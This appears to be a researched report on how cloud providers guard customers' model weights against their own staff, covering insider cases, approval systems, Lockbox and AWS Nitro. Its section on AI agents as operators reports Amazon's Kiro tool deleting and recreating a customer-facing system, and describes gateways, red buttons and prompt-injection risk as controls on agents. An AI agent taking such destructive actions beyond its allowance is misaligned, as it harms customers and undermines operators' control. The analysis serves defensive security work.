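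Both men had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015, and Sohaib had misused his access at the State Department. Opexus ran background checks before hiring them, but these evidently did not stop it from giving them access to government data. Sims attributes the dismissal to the company's discovery of the old convictions, while Information Age attributes it to the stolen password.

A federal jury found Sohaib Akhter guilty of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to *Federal Jury Convicts Sohaib Akhter in US Government Database Deletion* (Apostol, 2026). The court set his sentencing for 9 September 2026. His brother Muneeb, whose access the two used for the deletions, signed a plea deal and has since tried to withdraw it.

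Opexus is much smaller than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an employee there could apparently do a great deal of damage alone, so the case is poor evidence of what an employee could do at one of the largest providers. It is better evidence of the harm that a short delay in closing an account can do. The company had already decided that it did not trust the brothers, but it left one account open for an hour, and its customers lost 96 databases as a result. Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast connection would take less than an hour.

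### When employees took the provider's own secrets

Two other cases involved Google engineers and the company's own information. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former engineer of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he copied the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. This method would work for a password or a description of how a customer's systems are set up, but not for a terabyte of weights.

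In May 2026, prosecutors charged another Google engineer with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcomes of events. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he bet about $2.75 million on Google-related markets between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly got the information from an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", after certifying that he understood the company's rules. No court has yet tested these allegations.

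Neither case involved a loss of customers' data. Both are evidence that well-paid engineers at a large provider will sometimes risk prison for money, and that promises to follow a policy do not reliably stop them. Both led to criminal charges, so an insider at Google has reason to fear being caught. But we only know about cases that were detected, so we cannot infer from these two how many insiders were never caught.

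| Case | Customer data within reach | How it came to light | Duration | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2010 | Personal accounts of several users | Press report, which Google confirmed | Not public | Dismissed him; promised more log audits |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | A customer's own alert | At least six weeks | Replaced keys, fixed the token check, improved monitoring |
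| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Possibly some customers' stored secrets | Hugging Face's own detection | Not public | Revoked tokens, notified users |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Potentially any tenant; no known abuse | An outside researcher | Fixed three days after his report; age of the flaw unclear | Fixed the check, restricted Actor tokens |
| Opexus, 2025 | 96 government databases, agency files and tax data | The deletions themselves | About an hour of deletions; the charges cover a week | Had already dismissed both men, but left one with access |
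| Hugging Face, 2026 | Five datasets and some search records | Hugging Face's own detection | About four and a half days | Closed the entry points, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials |

The dispute over Microsoft's use of support engineers in China is different because it concerns who should have access, not proven misuse.

### Has anyone stolen weights this way?

None of these cases involved a provider's employee stealing a customer's model weights, and no one has tied the leaks that RAND counted to a cloud provider. But a short list of known incidents is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

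The loss of 96 databases was obvious, but someone could copy a developer's weights without disrupting the model. The theft might show only in the provider's logs, and even Microsoft lacked the logs to establish when and how it had lost one of its most important keys.

Customers also depend on providers to tell them about flaws and break-ins. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft warned the victims of Storm-0558, but some mistook the warnings for spam and ignored them. Don Bacon, a member of the US Congress, received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent and learned only later from the FBI that someone had broken into his account.

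Whether a theft becomes known also depends on what the thief does with the weights. Publishing them or selling a suspiciously similar model would expose the theft. An intelligence service that used them privately would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and it is the kind of thief most able to recruit an operator or take over an operator's account. The record is also short, because although cloud providers have rented out computers for about two decades, they have hosted models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train for only a few years.

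## How do providers stop one employee from acting alone?

Muneeb Akhter could delete 96 government databases by himself, apparently because Opexus did not require a colleague's approval. The largest providers try to prevent this by removing their engineers' direct access to live systems and having a colleague or a program check what they do. Google's published account of these controls is probably the fullest.

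### Zero-touch production

Engineers traditionally repair a server by logging in and typing commands. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes the risks. A tired engineer can type the wrong cluster name and shut down a service that people are using. A clean-up script that no colleague has read can delete data on every machine. A malicious engineer, or an intruder with an engineer's credentials, can do the same on purpose. Google's rule is that every change to production, meaning the live systems that serve users, must be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made by a person through an audited emergency mechanism.

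The talk used a calculation to show why careful hiring is not enough. A healthy on-call rota needs about 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400 people with potentially dangerous access. If each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or just under 1.4%, for a single team and 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%, for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the same reasoning applies to dishonesty, so a provider can have good reason to trust each engineer and still expect one of them to make a serious mistake or act dishonestly.

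Engineers get a safe proxy instead of a login. The proxy is a program that runs only the commands on its list. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, run immediately, while commands that read or delete data need a colleague's approval. The proxy records who asked for what, when and why, and it can limit how much data passes through it. Czapiński and Wolafka said that this limit prevents anyone from copying user data at scale. For model weights, the limit may be the most valuable feature of the design, because it still works when a colleague approves a command they should have refused.

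Google's evidence that the rule works concerns outages, not theft. It examined a sample of its outage reports and estimated that zero-touch production could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages in scope. The estimate comes from people who were promoting the method. Google Cloud's only claim about staff access is that temporary grants of its most sensitive roles are "exceedingly rare". It also said in June 2024 that some services would need more time to adopt the latest controls. Its examples of services at the highest level include databases and file storage but no AI services. Because these are only examples, a developer cannot tell from them how well Google protects the systems that serve models.

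### Checking code before it runs

A safe proxy does not stop an engineer who changes the software itself. Google guards against this with a check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that decides which program runs on which of Google's machines.

At least one engineer other than the author must first review and approve the new code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate that lists the sources it used. When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg compares the certificate and the program's settings with a policy written by the service's owners. They must match before Borg starts the program and gives it the credentials it needs to request data from other services. Borg makes this check even when the person asking is authorized to run the service.

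Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes several exceptions. Services that hold no sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. In rare cases, other services may too, if they have an approved exception. Some services opt out of the blocking check and rely on a later one, which runs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any program that breaks the policy. Google does not review every outside change to the open-source code it imports, and model-serving software usually contains a lot of that code. Google also says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to the rapid trial and error of machine-learning development, and that it uses alternative controls there, which it does not describe.

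In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. Google does not list a second person's approval as a condition. It keeps a copy of the code and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service, but by the time anyone reads the notification, the code is already running and may have finished copying the weights. Google Cloud says no one can act alone, even in an emergency, on its foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities. An AI service would not normally be one of them.

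### Asking a second person

When the proxies are not enough, a Google engineer can ask to join a more powerful role for a limited time, typically less than a day. Another authorised employee must approve the request, a rule Google calls multi-party authorization. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also refer to an ongoing emergency.

The value of requiring approval depends on what the approver can see. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on building secure systems, explain that approving one narrow command is much safer than approving a broad role, because the approver knows exactly what will happen. They also recommend that engineers justify their access with a ticket number instead of free text, so that software can confirm that the ticket exists and that the data the engineer opened belongs to the customer who filed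 it.

A rough calculation for the 1,400 engineers shows the benefit of requiring two people. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal, and a theft requires two willing people on the same 14-person team. Each team contains 91 possible pairs, so the chance that it contains a willing pair is about 91 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.009%. Across 100 teams the chance is about 0.9%, compared with 75% if one person is enough. The calculation overstates the benefit because it assumes that people become dishonest independently of each other. In practice, a recruiter can approach both members of a pair, an employee can persuade a friend, and colleagues can be related, as the Akhter brothers were.

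### One request, from ticket to expiry

Microsoft's just-in-time access makes it possible to follow a request from start to finish. Suppose a ticket reports that an Azure storage service is failing, and the on-call engineer needs administrator rights to fix it.

A Microsoft support engineer's account has no standing access rights. Membership of a security group only allows the engineer to request certain roles. The engineer works from a Secure Admin Workstation, a locked-down computer that runs only the software needed for support work, and uses an internal tool called Lockbox to request a role on particular resources for a limited time. Microsoft says that Lockbox automatically rejects requests outside the engineer's role or above a set threshold. It sends the rest to an authorised reviewer and, if the job involves customer content and the customer has opted in, to the customer as well.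 Once approved, the engineer connects with a second login factor through a gateway that Microsoft monitors for unusual behaviour. The system automatically withdraws the engineer's rights when the approved period ends.

This last step would have helped at Opexus. If Microsoft dismissed an engineer by video call, he would have no administrator rights to misuse unless he already had an approved request open.

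| Stage | One employee alone | Two employees together | Outsider with one employee's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation and second factor | Passes | Pass | Fails, unless he also controls the workstation or captures a signed-in session |
| Automatic check | Fails outside his own role | Fail outside the requester's role | Fails outside the victim's role |
| Reviewer | Fails, unless his reason is convincing | Pass, if one of them may approve the other | Fails, unless his reason is convincing or he also controls a reviewer's account |
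| Monitoring | May raise an alert, perhaps too late | May raise an alert, perhaps too late | More likely to raise an alert, since he behaves differently from the victim |
| Expiry | Loses access, keeps what he copied | Lose access, keep what they copied | Loses access, keeps what he copied |

An employee acting alone has the best chance when a genuine repair ticket requires access to the disks that hold a developer's weights. The reviewer will rightly approve the request, leaving only monitoring and any limit on data volume as safeguards. Two employees working together can invent a reason for access, but they are still restricted to the roles their jobs allow. A reliability engineer for the mail service and his manager would probably get no closer to the weights together than the engineer would alone.

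A locked-down workstation makes it harder for an outsider to capture an engineer's token, as Storm-0558 did. Barrett and colleagues considered giving every privileged engineer a second computer, but judged it expensive and hard to sustain once managers lose interest. They propose that engineers confirm risky actions on a hardened phone instead. This stops an attacker who has taken over many of the company's computers and could otherwise use them to both request and approve an action. A dishonest engineer could still confirm his own request, so they recommend requiring a colleague's approval as well.

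### Habit, maintainers and emergencies

These controls depend on reviewers being willing to refuse requests. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". A reviewer who sees dozens of legitimate requests a week also has little reason to suspect the next one. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting reviewers report a request to a security team afterwards and having someone independent check a share of all approvals. In their accounts of these controls, neither Google nor Microsoft reports how often reviewers refuse requests, so it is hard to know how much scrutiny the average request receives.

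Engineers also have to repair the approval system when it breaks, and it may then be unable to approve their access. At Google, a few teams that work on the lowest layers can still log in to machines, but they need a colleague's approval unless the controls have locked out the engineers who need to repair them. In a lockout, one person may log in alone. Google creates the keys for this in an auditable process, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and keeps a full transcript of each session. Google Cloud does not say how many people can access the keys. A transcript is not a complete safeguard either. Barrett and colleagues warn that a motivated and knowledgeable insider "can trivially bypass" many tools that record such sessions.

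The plans for smaller failures are looser. In the 2019 design, an engineer who found the approval service down could give a reason and ask to act alone, which would probably alert the security team. If the proxy was down, the engineer could ask to join the group that had the old direct access. An attacker who broke these tools would face weaker controls, although the failure would draw attention to them.

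For break-glass access, the emergency route around normal approvals, Google mostly relies on review afterwards, which cannot recover a file that has already left its systems. A team may go through the past week's emergency accesses at its regular meeting, where colleagues can notice that someone keeps opening a system he does not need. They know the work well enough to recognise a disguised theft, but they may also be his friends. A central security team looks for outsiders, because an intruder who moves between teams may do only one or two odd things in each. It can also set alarms that few employees know about.

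Emergencies may also become more common. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Exchange Online failed for about a day in November 2026, leaving 450 million users without email. Microsoft blamed software bugs. The US director of national intelligence attributed that month's outages at several organisations to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before, now that AI models find so many of them. If he is right, engineers will make more urgent changes, and reviewers will have less time for each.

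### AI agents as operators

Providers have begun to give operator permissions to AI agents as well as to people. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts, looks for the cause and chooses a repair. It has worked on thousands of incidents. An engineer must approve critical repairs, but the agent handles minor incidents without approval.

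AI Operator cannot change a system directly and must send its proposal to a separate gateway that applies fixed rules. The gateway tries out the change without applying it, confirms that it relates to an open incident, and checks for other changes in progress. If the risk looks too high, the gateway refers the decision to an engineer. Google's agents have their own identities, separate from those of the people who built them, and receive permissions only when they need them. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent's work at once.

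Google's rule about a second person therefore applies differently to agents than to people, because a program takes the second person's place for minor incidents. This is arguably consistent with the 2019 rule, which allowed automation to change live systems, but a colleague could read that kind of automation before it ran, which is not possible with an agent's decisions. The gateway's checks also seem to guard mainly against outages, so they might let an agent copy a file, since copying breaks nothing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do list prompt injection, in which someone plants text that steers a model, among the dangers. An agent that reads logs and customers' complaints takes in a lot of text that outsiders wrote.

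In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had deleted and recreated a customer-facing system two months earlier, causing a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's summary, AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

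The dispute is largely about blame, since by either account one engineer's role gave a tool enough access to damage a live service. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that some access had not required it before. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this would not stop a dishonest engineer, because the request goes to the engineer using the tool.

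Cost Explorer helps customers track their spending, so the incident is poor evidence about access to weights. Agents also seem to have caused few of the worst failures so far. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Microsoft's description of its just-in-time process mentions engineers but not agents.

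Amazon's retail business went further in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers must now get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not its root cause.

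Requiring more human review may not work for long. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to increase the volume of code four- to tenfold, and warn that reading it line by line would lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping. They want engineers to approve designs and policies instead, while a separate AI agent tests the code. Binary Authorization could still confirm that the code had passed review, even if no person had read it.

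## How can a cloud host be built so that staff cannot log in to it?

The approval systems at Google and Microsoft limit who can use a powerful login and for how long. AWS instead designed its hosts without a login for staff. The design, called Nitro, combines hardware and software and launched in 2017. According to AWS (2024), Nitro underlies every machine introduced since the beginning of 2018 on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, but most of what outsiders know about Nitro comes from AWS documents.

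### Moving the provider's work off the main board

On a conventional host, the hypervisor depends on a privileged management system that controls the hardware and the drivers for disks and network cards. This system is called "dom0" in the open-source hypervisor Xen and the "parent partition" in Microsoft's Hyper-V. Engineers who log in to the host work from this system.

Nitro has no such system. AWS divided its work among Nitro Cards, small computers with their own processors and firmware that sit in the same case as the server's main board, where customers' virtual machines run. The cards connect to the main board through PCIe, the standard internal link for devices such as accelerators, and handle its network and storage traffic, including encryption. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory, where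 neither staff nor customers' software can reach them.

One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others and is the only link between the server and AWS's control plane. When the server starts, the Controller checks its own software in stages, beginning with code that the manufacturer built into the chip. If any stage has changed, the keys for the next one stay locked, and AWS takes the server out of service before a customer can use it. The Controller then checks the main board's firmware. Until it finishes, a separate Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset so that they cannot run anything. The Security Chip also stops the processors from rewriting the firmware later.

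Finally, the Controller loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board. This hypervisor starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory and processors among them, and assigns devices such as GPUs. AWS left out a command line, networking and a general-purpose file system, so engineers have nowhere to type commands. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the hypervisor would also find few tools there for going further.

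### What staff use instead of a login

Staff maintain the hosts by sending commands, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine, through the control plane to the Controller. The Controller verifies the sender's identity and permissions and logs each command. Each part of the control plane can send only the commands it needs, and AWS says that no command returns customer data.

AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a further restriction, under which the hypervisor and the Controller answer commands but never start a connection. Even usage measurements and logs leave the host only when the control plane collects them. If either component tries to make contact, AWS treats this as a sign of faulty firmware or a break-in, and its systems are meant to raise an alarm. A tampered hypervisor would therefore have trouble sending a terabyte of weights anywhere, even if it could read them.

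The design makes some repairs harder because AWS's engineers cannot investigate a subtle fault on the server where it happens. AWS says that in rare cases, when a customer asks, its engineers work with them to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. The no-login promise concerns production hosts, so an AI developer should be careful about what it loads onto a debugging machine. A file of random numbers the size of the real weights would often be enough to reproduce the fault.

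### Proving that virtual machines stay apart

Removing the login does not help if a bug in the hypervisor exposes one customer's memory to someone else. The Nitro Hypervisor is small but not trivial. According to AWS's description of the components, it contains no support for device drivers, yet Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* lists device drivers and business logic among its jobs. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces separation between virtual machines into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It announced the engine in December 2025 for servers with Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor, and InfoQ (2026) covered the servers' general release the following June.

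The engine runs beneath the ordinary hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that it controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The hypervisor still decides when to create or move a virtual machine, but it can no longer access a customer's memory directly. It has to send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting on it. Customers on Graviton5 cannot switch the engine off.

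AWS checked the engine with formal verification. This method uses mathematical proof to show that a model of the program behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are tried.

For each operation, AWS's engineers wrote a contract stating what must be true before the operation starts and what will be true when it ends. They then worked backwards through the code to find the weakest condition under which it runs correctly, and had to prove that the contract's starting conditions always guarantee that condition. If an operation adds *x* and *y*, for example, the starting conditions must guarantee that the two numbers are small enough for the sum to fit in the space reserved for it. The engineers checked their reasoning with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and rejects any step that breaks the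 rules of logic.

AWS claims to have proved four properties of the engine. It is memory-safe, so it never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. It never crashes with a runtime error. It is functionally correct, meaning each operation does what its contract specifies. It also preserves the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine, so no unauthorised party can read or change the machine's private data.

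Confidentiality is the most relevant property for weights, and AWS defines it through a comparison. Imagine two servers, *s* and *t*, that are identical except that a virtual machine on each holds different private weights. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer outside the virtual machine cannot tell the servers apart. The proof has to show that for every operation,

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*),

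where step(*s*) is the state of server *s* after the operation. If the operation copied even one bit of the weights to a place the observer could read, there would be some pair of servers that looked different afterwards, and the proof would fail. The proof does allow certain permitted flows of information out of a virtual machine, so its value depends partly on how narrowly AWS defined them.

The proof's coverage is still incomplete. Saidi, an AWS vice president, writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the team behind the proof, adds power management and part of memory fault handling. The team had not yet covered PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines. Accelerators are PCI devices, so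 this gap would matter a good deal on a host that serves a model.

As Saidi acknowledges, the proof also assumes that the compiler correctly translates the engine's code into processor instructions and that the hardware behaves like the engineers' model of it. The proof does not cover the Nitro Cards, which run different software. AWS used formal methods on parts of that software, including the code the Controller uses to read messages from the network.

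In 2021, before AWS verified its hypervisor, Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM, a research hypervisor with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines secure. AWS claims to be the first to verify a hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The best evidence that such proofs are useful in practice comes from seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers verified with Isabelle. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, though they still test the rest.

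Outsiders could check the logic of AWS's proof without much computing power. Amazon Science reports that an ordinary laptop could run a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour, though the proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by the following summer. Checking whether the model and the permitted flows match the real server would take much longer and require expert judgement. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would let customers review the code and proofs, but at the June release Saidi still described this as a plan.

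### Do GPU and Trainium machines have the same protection?

The machines that run AI models also have no staff login. AWS says nobody at the company has a mechanism to access its Trainium and Inferentia machines, which use Amazon's own AI chips, or its P4, P5, G5 and G6 machines, which use GPUs.

The mathematical proof applies only to machines with the Isolation Engine. The first of these, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose virtual machines suited to jobs such as databases and web services. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the engine's white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", but AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5. A developer whose GPUs sit in a host with another processor relies on the older hypervisor, which AWS has tested but not mathematically verified.

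This gap is smaller than it may seem, because the proof mainly protects against a bug in the hypervisor or an attack through it, and most of the ways an operator could reach weights do not depend on such a bug. Neither kind of host has a login for staff, and that is a more important protection against them than the proof.

### Does Bedrock's promise cover the supplier's weights?

AWS runs the inference servers in Amazon Bedrock, so even if the host has no login, its staff could still log in to the operating system inside the virtual machine. AWS says it has closed this route in Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models. AWS (2026) originally described Mantle as the engine behind one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. AWS now says both endpoints use it.

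According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS left the usual remote login tools out of Mantle, including the serial console that administrators use when a machine's network fails. Mantle accepts only signed software updates. The services that handle weights and run models also use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software a machine is running, so an altered machine should be detectable.

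The zero-operator-access claim concerns "customer data", and the post's examples are prompts and completions (the model's answers), not the supplier's weights. In this arrangement, Anthropic, for instance, is a supplier to AWS, and the customer is the company that sends the prompts. The post says that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model provider can access customer data. It contains no equivalent promise to the model provider about its weights. A customer that fine-tunes its own model on Bedrock has a stronger case that the resulting weights are customer data.

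The same measures should protect the supplier's weights while Mantle is running them, because an engineer who cannot log in to an inference server to read prompts cannot log in to copy weights either. But AWS also keeps the weights outside those servers, in the account that the Bedrock team operates. For Bedrock as a whole, the post describes a lower standard, which lets staff get limited, temporary and logged access to systems that store or process customer data.

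A supplier would want its contract to cover the weights from delivery to deletion, including backups. Large suppliers may well have such terms, but their contracts are not public.

### What Microsoft and Google publish about their hosts

Google's Titan chips and Titanium cards do some of the same work as Nitro's hardware, and most of Google's engineers work through safe proxies, much as AWS's staff work through the Controller. Unlike AWS, Google still allows logins to its hosts, for a few teams that work on low-level systems and for lockouts.

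Microsoft's Azure Boost also moves some network and storage work to separate hardware. Azure's hypervisor is a version of Hyper-V, which normally has a parent partition, the kind of management system that AWS removed. Microsoft relies mainly on just-in-time approvals to protect against its own staff.

Google's approach has the practical advantage that an engineer can still repair a machine when the normal tools have failed. AWS has given that up and says it must therefore test more thoroughly before release. For a developer worried about one dishonest engineer, the AWS design is better on paper because nobody has to judge whether a login request is genuine, whereas Google's and Microsoft's designs depend on a reviewer noticing that something is wrong.

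That judgement compares published designs, not how well each company follows them. Google and Microsoft also offer confidential computing, which makes it matter less who can log in to the host.

### Renting the whole physical server

A developer can avoid the provider's hypervisor by renting a bare-metal server. On AWS, the Nitro Cards and the Security Chip stay in the server, but the customer's software runs directly on the main processors. Customers can also install their own hypervisor, as VMware does with ESXi on AWS's I3 servers (All Things Distributed, *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, 2020).

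No other customer shares the processors or memory, which also removes the risk of one breaking out of its own virtual machine. A developer that runs a model on every GPU in a server would have little reason to share the server anyway.

In exchange, the developer must itself update any hypervisor it installs, whereas AWS can replace the Nitro Hypervisor while customers' machines keep running. On a Graviton5 server, the developer would also give up the Isolation Engine, which is part of the Nitro Hypervisor. It also cannot remove the provider altogether, because the Controller can still start, stop and reset the server, and disk and network traffic still passes through the Nitro Cards.

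Bare metal also makes firmware protection more important, because a customer with full control of a machine might alter its firmware in a way that could affect the next customer. On AWS, the Security Chip prevents this. It also sits between the main processors and the management controller and restricts their connection. A developer renting from a specialist GPU cloud should ask what provides the same protection there, since "bare metal" means only that there is no hypervisor.

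### Who can change the firmware?

Nitro's protections are largely software that AWS can replace, so the design's security depends on who can write, approve and sign updates.

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how AWS updates the system's software. At least one other engineer or stakeholder reviews every change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a reviewer programme. Significant changes also go through a security review. An automated system then builds and tests the software, and no one can skip its checks. The key that signs updates is accessible only through this system, which logs each use. A separate system installs the update in stages across AWS's data centres and reverses it if something behaves abnormally.

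A dishonest engineer would therefore need two reviewers to cooperate or miss the change. If one engineer in a thousand were willing to steal, independently of the others, the chance that an author and both reviewers were all willing would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The real risk is higher because honest reviewers can miss a harmful change. Some of the most damaging changes look like ordinary mistakes, such as a missing check on a memory address.

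Installing updates in stages mainly protects against updates that break something. An update that copied data without disturbing customers' machines might not trigger the monitoring. It would also reach machines that already have weights loaded, because AWS updates the hypervisor and the cards without restarting customers' machines. Customers barely notice these updates, so they have little chance to object.

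The cards are probably a greater concern than the hypervisor. They encrypt and decrypt data on its way to and from storage, so weights stored on an AWS disk pass through them in readable form unless the developer encrypted the file first. They also carry the server's network traffic, which gives tampered card software a way to send data out that the hypervisor lacks. On Graviton5, the Isolation Engine stops a tampered hypervisor from reading customers' memory, but it does not stop tampered cards from reading the data they handle.

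In its account of the process, AWS does not say who maintains the build and signing system or how many people could change its rules. Those people have more power over the firmware than someone who only writes code for it. The process also depends on AWS's managers wanting it to work. The claim that "No AWS operator can bypass these controls" applies to individual employees, and the company as a whole can still write and sign any firmware it chooses.

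### Which services above the host keep their own staff access?

Nitro protects the host, but the weights are usually stored elsewhere in the cloud too. The table shows how the Nitro design affects the main ways to reach a developer's weights on a rented virtual machine.

| Route to the weights | What Nitro changes | What an insider could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Host login | AWS says none exists | Nothing on a production host; debugging hardware if the customer agrees to use it |
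| Hypervisor memory access | No command returns a customer's memory | A harmful update that passes review |
| Disk snapshot | Nitro Cards keep the disk's encryption keys away from staff | Copying the disk through the control plane, if he can also use the key |
| Storage back end | Nothing; it is a separate service | Misusing the storage software's permissions |
| Key management service | Nothing; AWS makes a separate no-access claim for it | Misusing a customer's permission to decrypt |
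| Control-plane identity | Limits the commands that reach the host | Acting with the permissions of the customer's account |
| Shipping code | Two reviews and automated signing for Nitro software | A harmful change to another service, under that service's own rules |

AWS promises that its staff cannot read data on encrypted EBS volumes, the network disks that customers attach to virtual machines. The promise does not cover model weights that a developer stores on an unencrypted volume.

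The services in the lower half of the table have their own engineers, tools and emergency procedures. If a developer loads its weights from S3, an insider on the S3 team would not need access to a Nitro host to try to reach them. AWS separately claims that its services cannot use a customer's resources without authorisation, but that claim depends on the design of the storage and key services, not on Nitro's lack of a login.

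## What can customers see and refuse when staff ask for access?

Engineers who run storage, databases and managed AI services sometimes have to look at a customer's data to repair a fault, even in a cloud whose hosts have no login. A lockbox lets the customer approve or deny a request before the provider's staff see the data. An access-transparency log records what the staff did, and the customer can read it. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and AWS all offer controls like these, but they differ in which kinds of access they leave out.

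### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, from ticket to log

Suppose an AI developer keeps its weights in Azure Storage, and its inference servers can no longer read them. One of the developer's employees opens a support ticket. If standard tools don't solve the problem, a Microsoft engineer requests extra permissions through the just-in-time system.

According to Microsoft, that system evaluates the request's scope, its permission level and how securely the engineer has signed in. Customers hear about the request only if the job requires direct access to their data.

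Microsoft then emails the customer's approvers. If the request concerns resources in one subscription (the unit under which a customer rents and pays for Azure services), the approvers are its owners and anyone with a special approver role. If it concerns the whole tenant, only a Global Administrator can answer. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft was preparing a narrower role for tenant-wide requests, so that companies would not have to grant their most powerful role just to answer lockbox requests.

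The approver can open the original ticket to see why the engineer is asking. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. The customer's activity log shows that Microsoft created the request and whether someone approved it, denied it or let it expire. These entries don't list the files the engineer opened afterwards.

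Microsoft recognises as approvers only people who already hold the right role when it begins to process the request. Many companies let their own staff activate powerful roles only when they need them, and a subscription owner who activates the role after the email arrives is too late. Such a company may therefore have nobody who can approve a request that arrives at night. Giving a few people the special approver role permanently should avoid this.

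Lockbox for Azure is free, but a Global Administrator must switch it on for the whole tenant. The customer also needs a support plan from Microsoft. Miller notes that this could exclude companies that buy their Azure support from someone else.

### Which AI services Lockbox covers

Topedia counted 42 Azure services that supported Lockbox in June 2026. The list includes OpenAI, Azure AI Services and Azure AI Search. It also includes virtual machines, storage and the Kubernetes service (which manages clusters of software containers), so it covers most of what a developer would rent to host its own model.

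On Azure's OpenAI service, the company that sends the prompts approves access requests because it holds the subscription. Lockbox lets that company refuse access to its own data, but gives OpenAI no way to refuse access to the weights of the models that Microsoft runs there.

Microsoft 365, the office software suite, has a separate Customer Lockbox that covers conversations with its Copilot assistant through support for Exchange Online, the mail service. A support manager must approve an engineer's request before the customer sees it. The customer then has 12 hours to answer, compared with four days in Azure, and the engineer can have access for at most four hours. The customer's audit log lists the engineer's actions under the name "Microsoft Operator", so it is more informative than Azure's record of decisions. The notification email, unlike Azure's, contains no sign-in link, so an approver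 should suspect that an email with one is forged. The Microsoft 365 version requires Microsoft's E5 licence or a paid addition to a cheaper one.

Two changes in June 2026 make Copilot's Lockbox protection harder to interpret. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that since June, OpenAI-operated computers can handle some Copilot requests, under an arrangement similar to one Microsoft already had with Anthropic. Microsoft describes Lockbox as a check on its own engineers, so customers should ask whether it also binds staff at those two companies. Also in June, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), Microsoft removed Customer Lockbox from a contractual list of compliance services without announcing it. Lockbox still appears elsewhere in the terms, and SAMexpert could not tell whether the change affects Microsoft's obligations.

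### Google's log and its approval button

Google's Access Transparency logs staff access, and Access Approval lets the customer refuse it. A customer must enable Access Transparency before using Access Approval.

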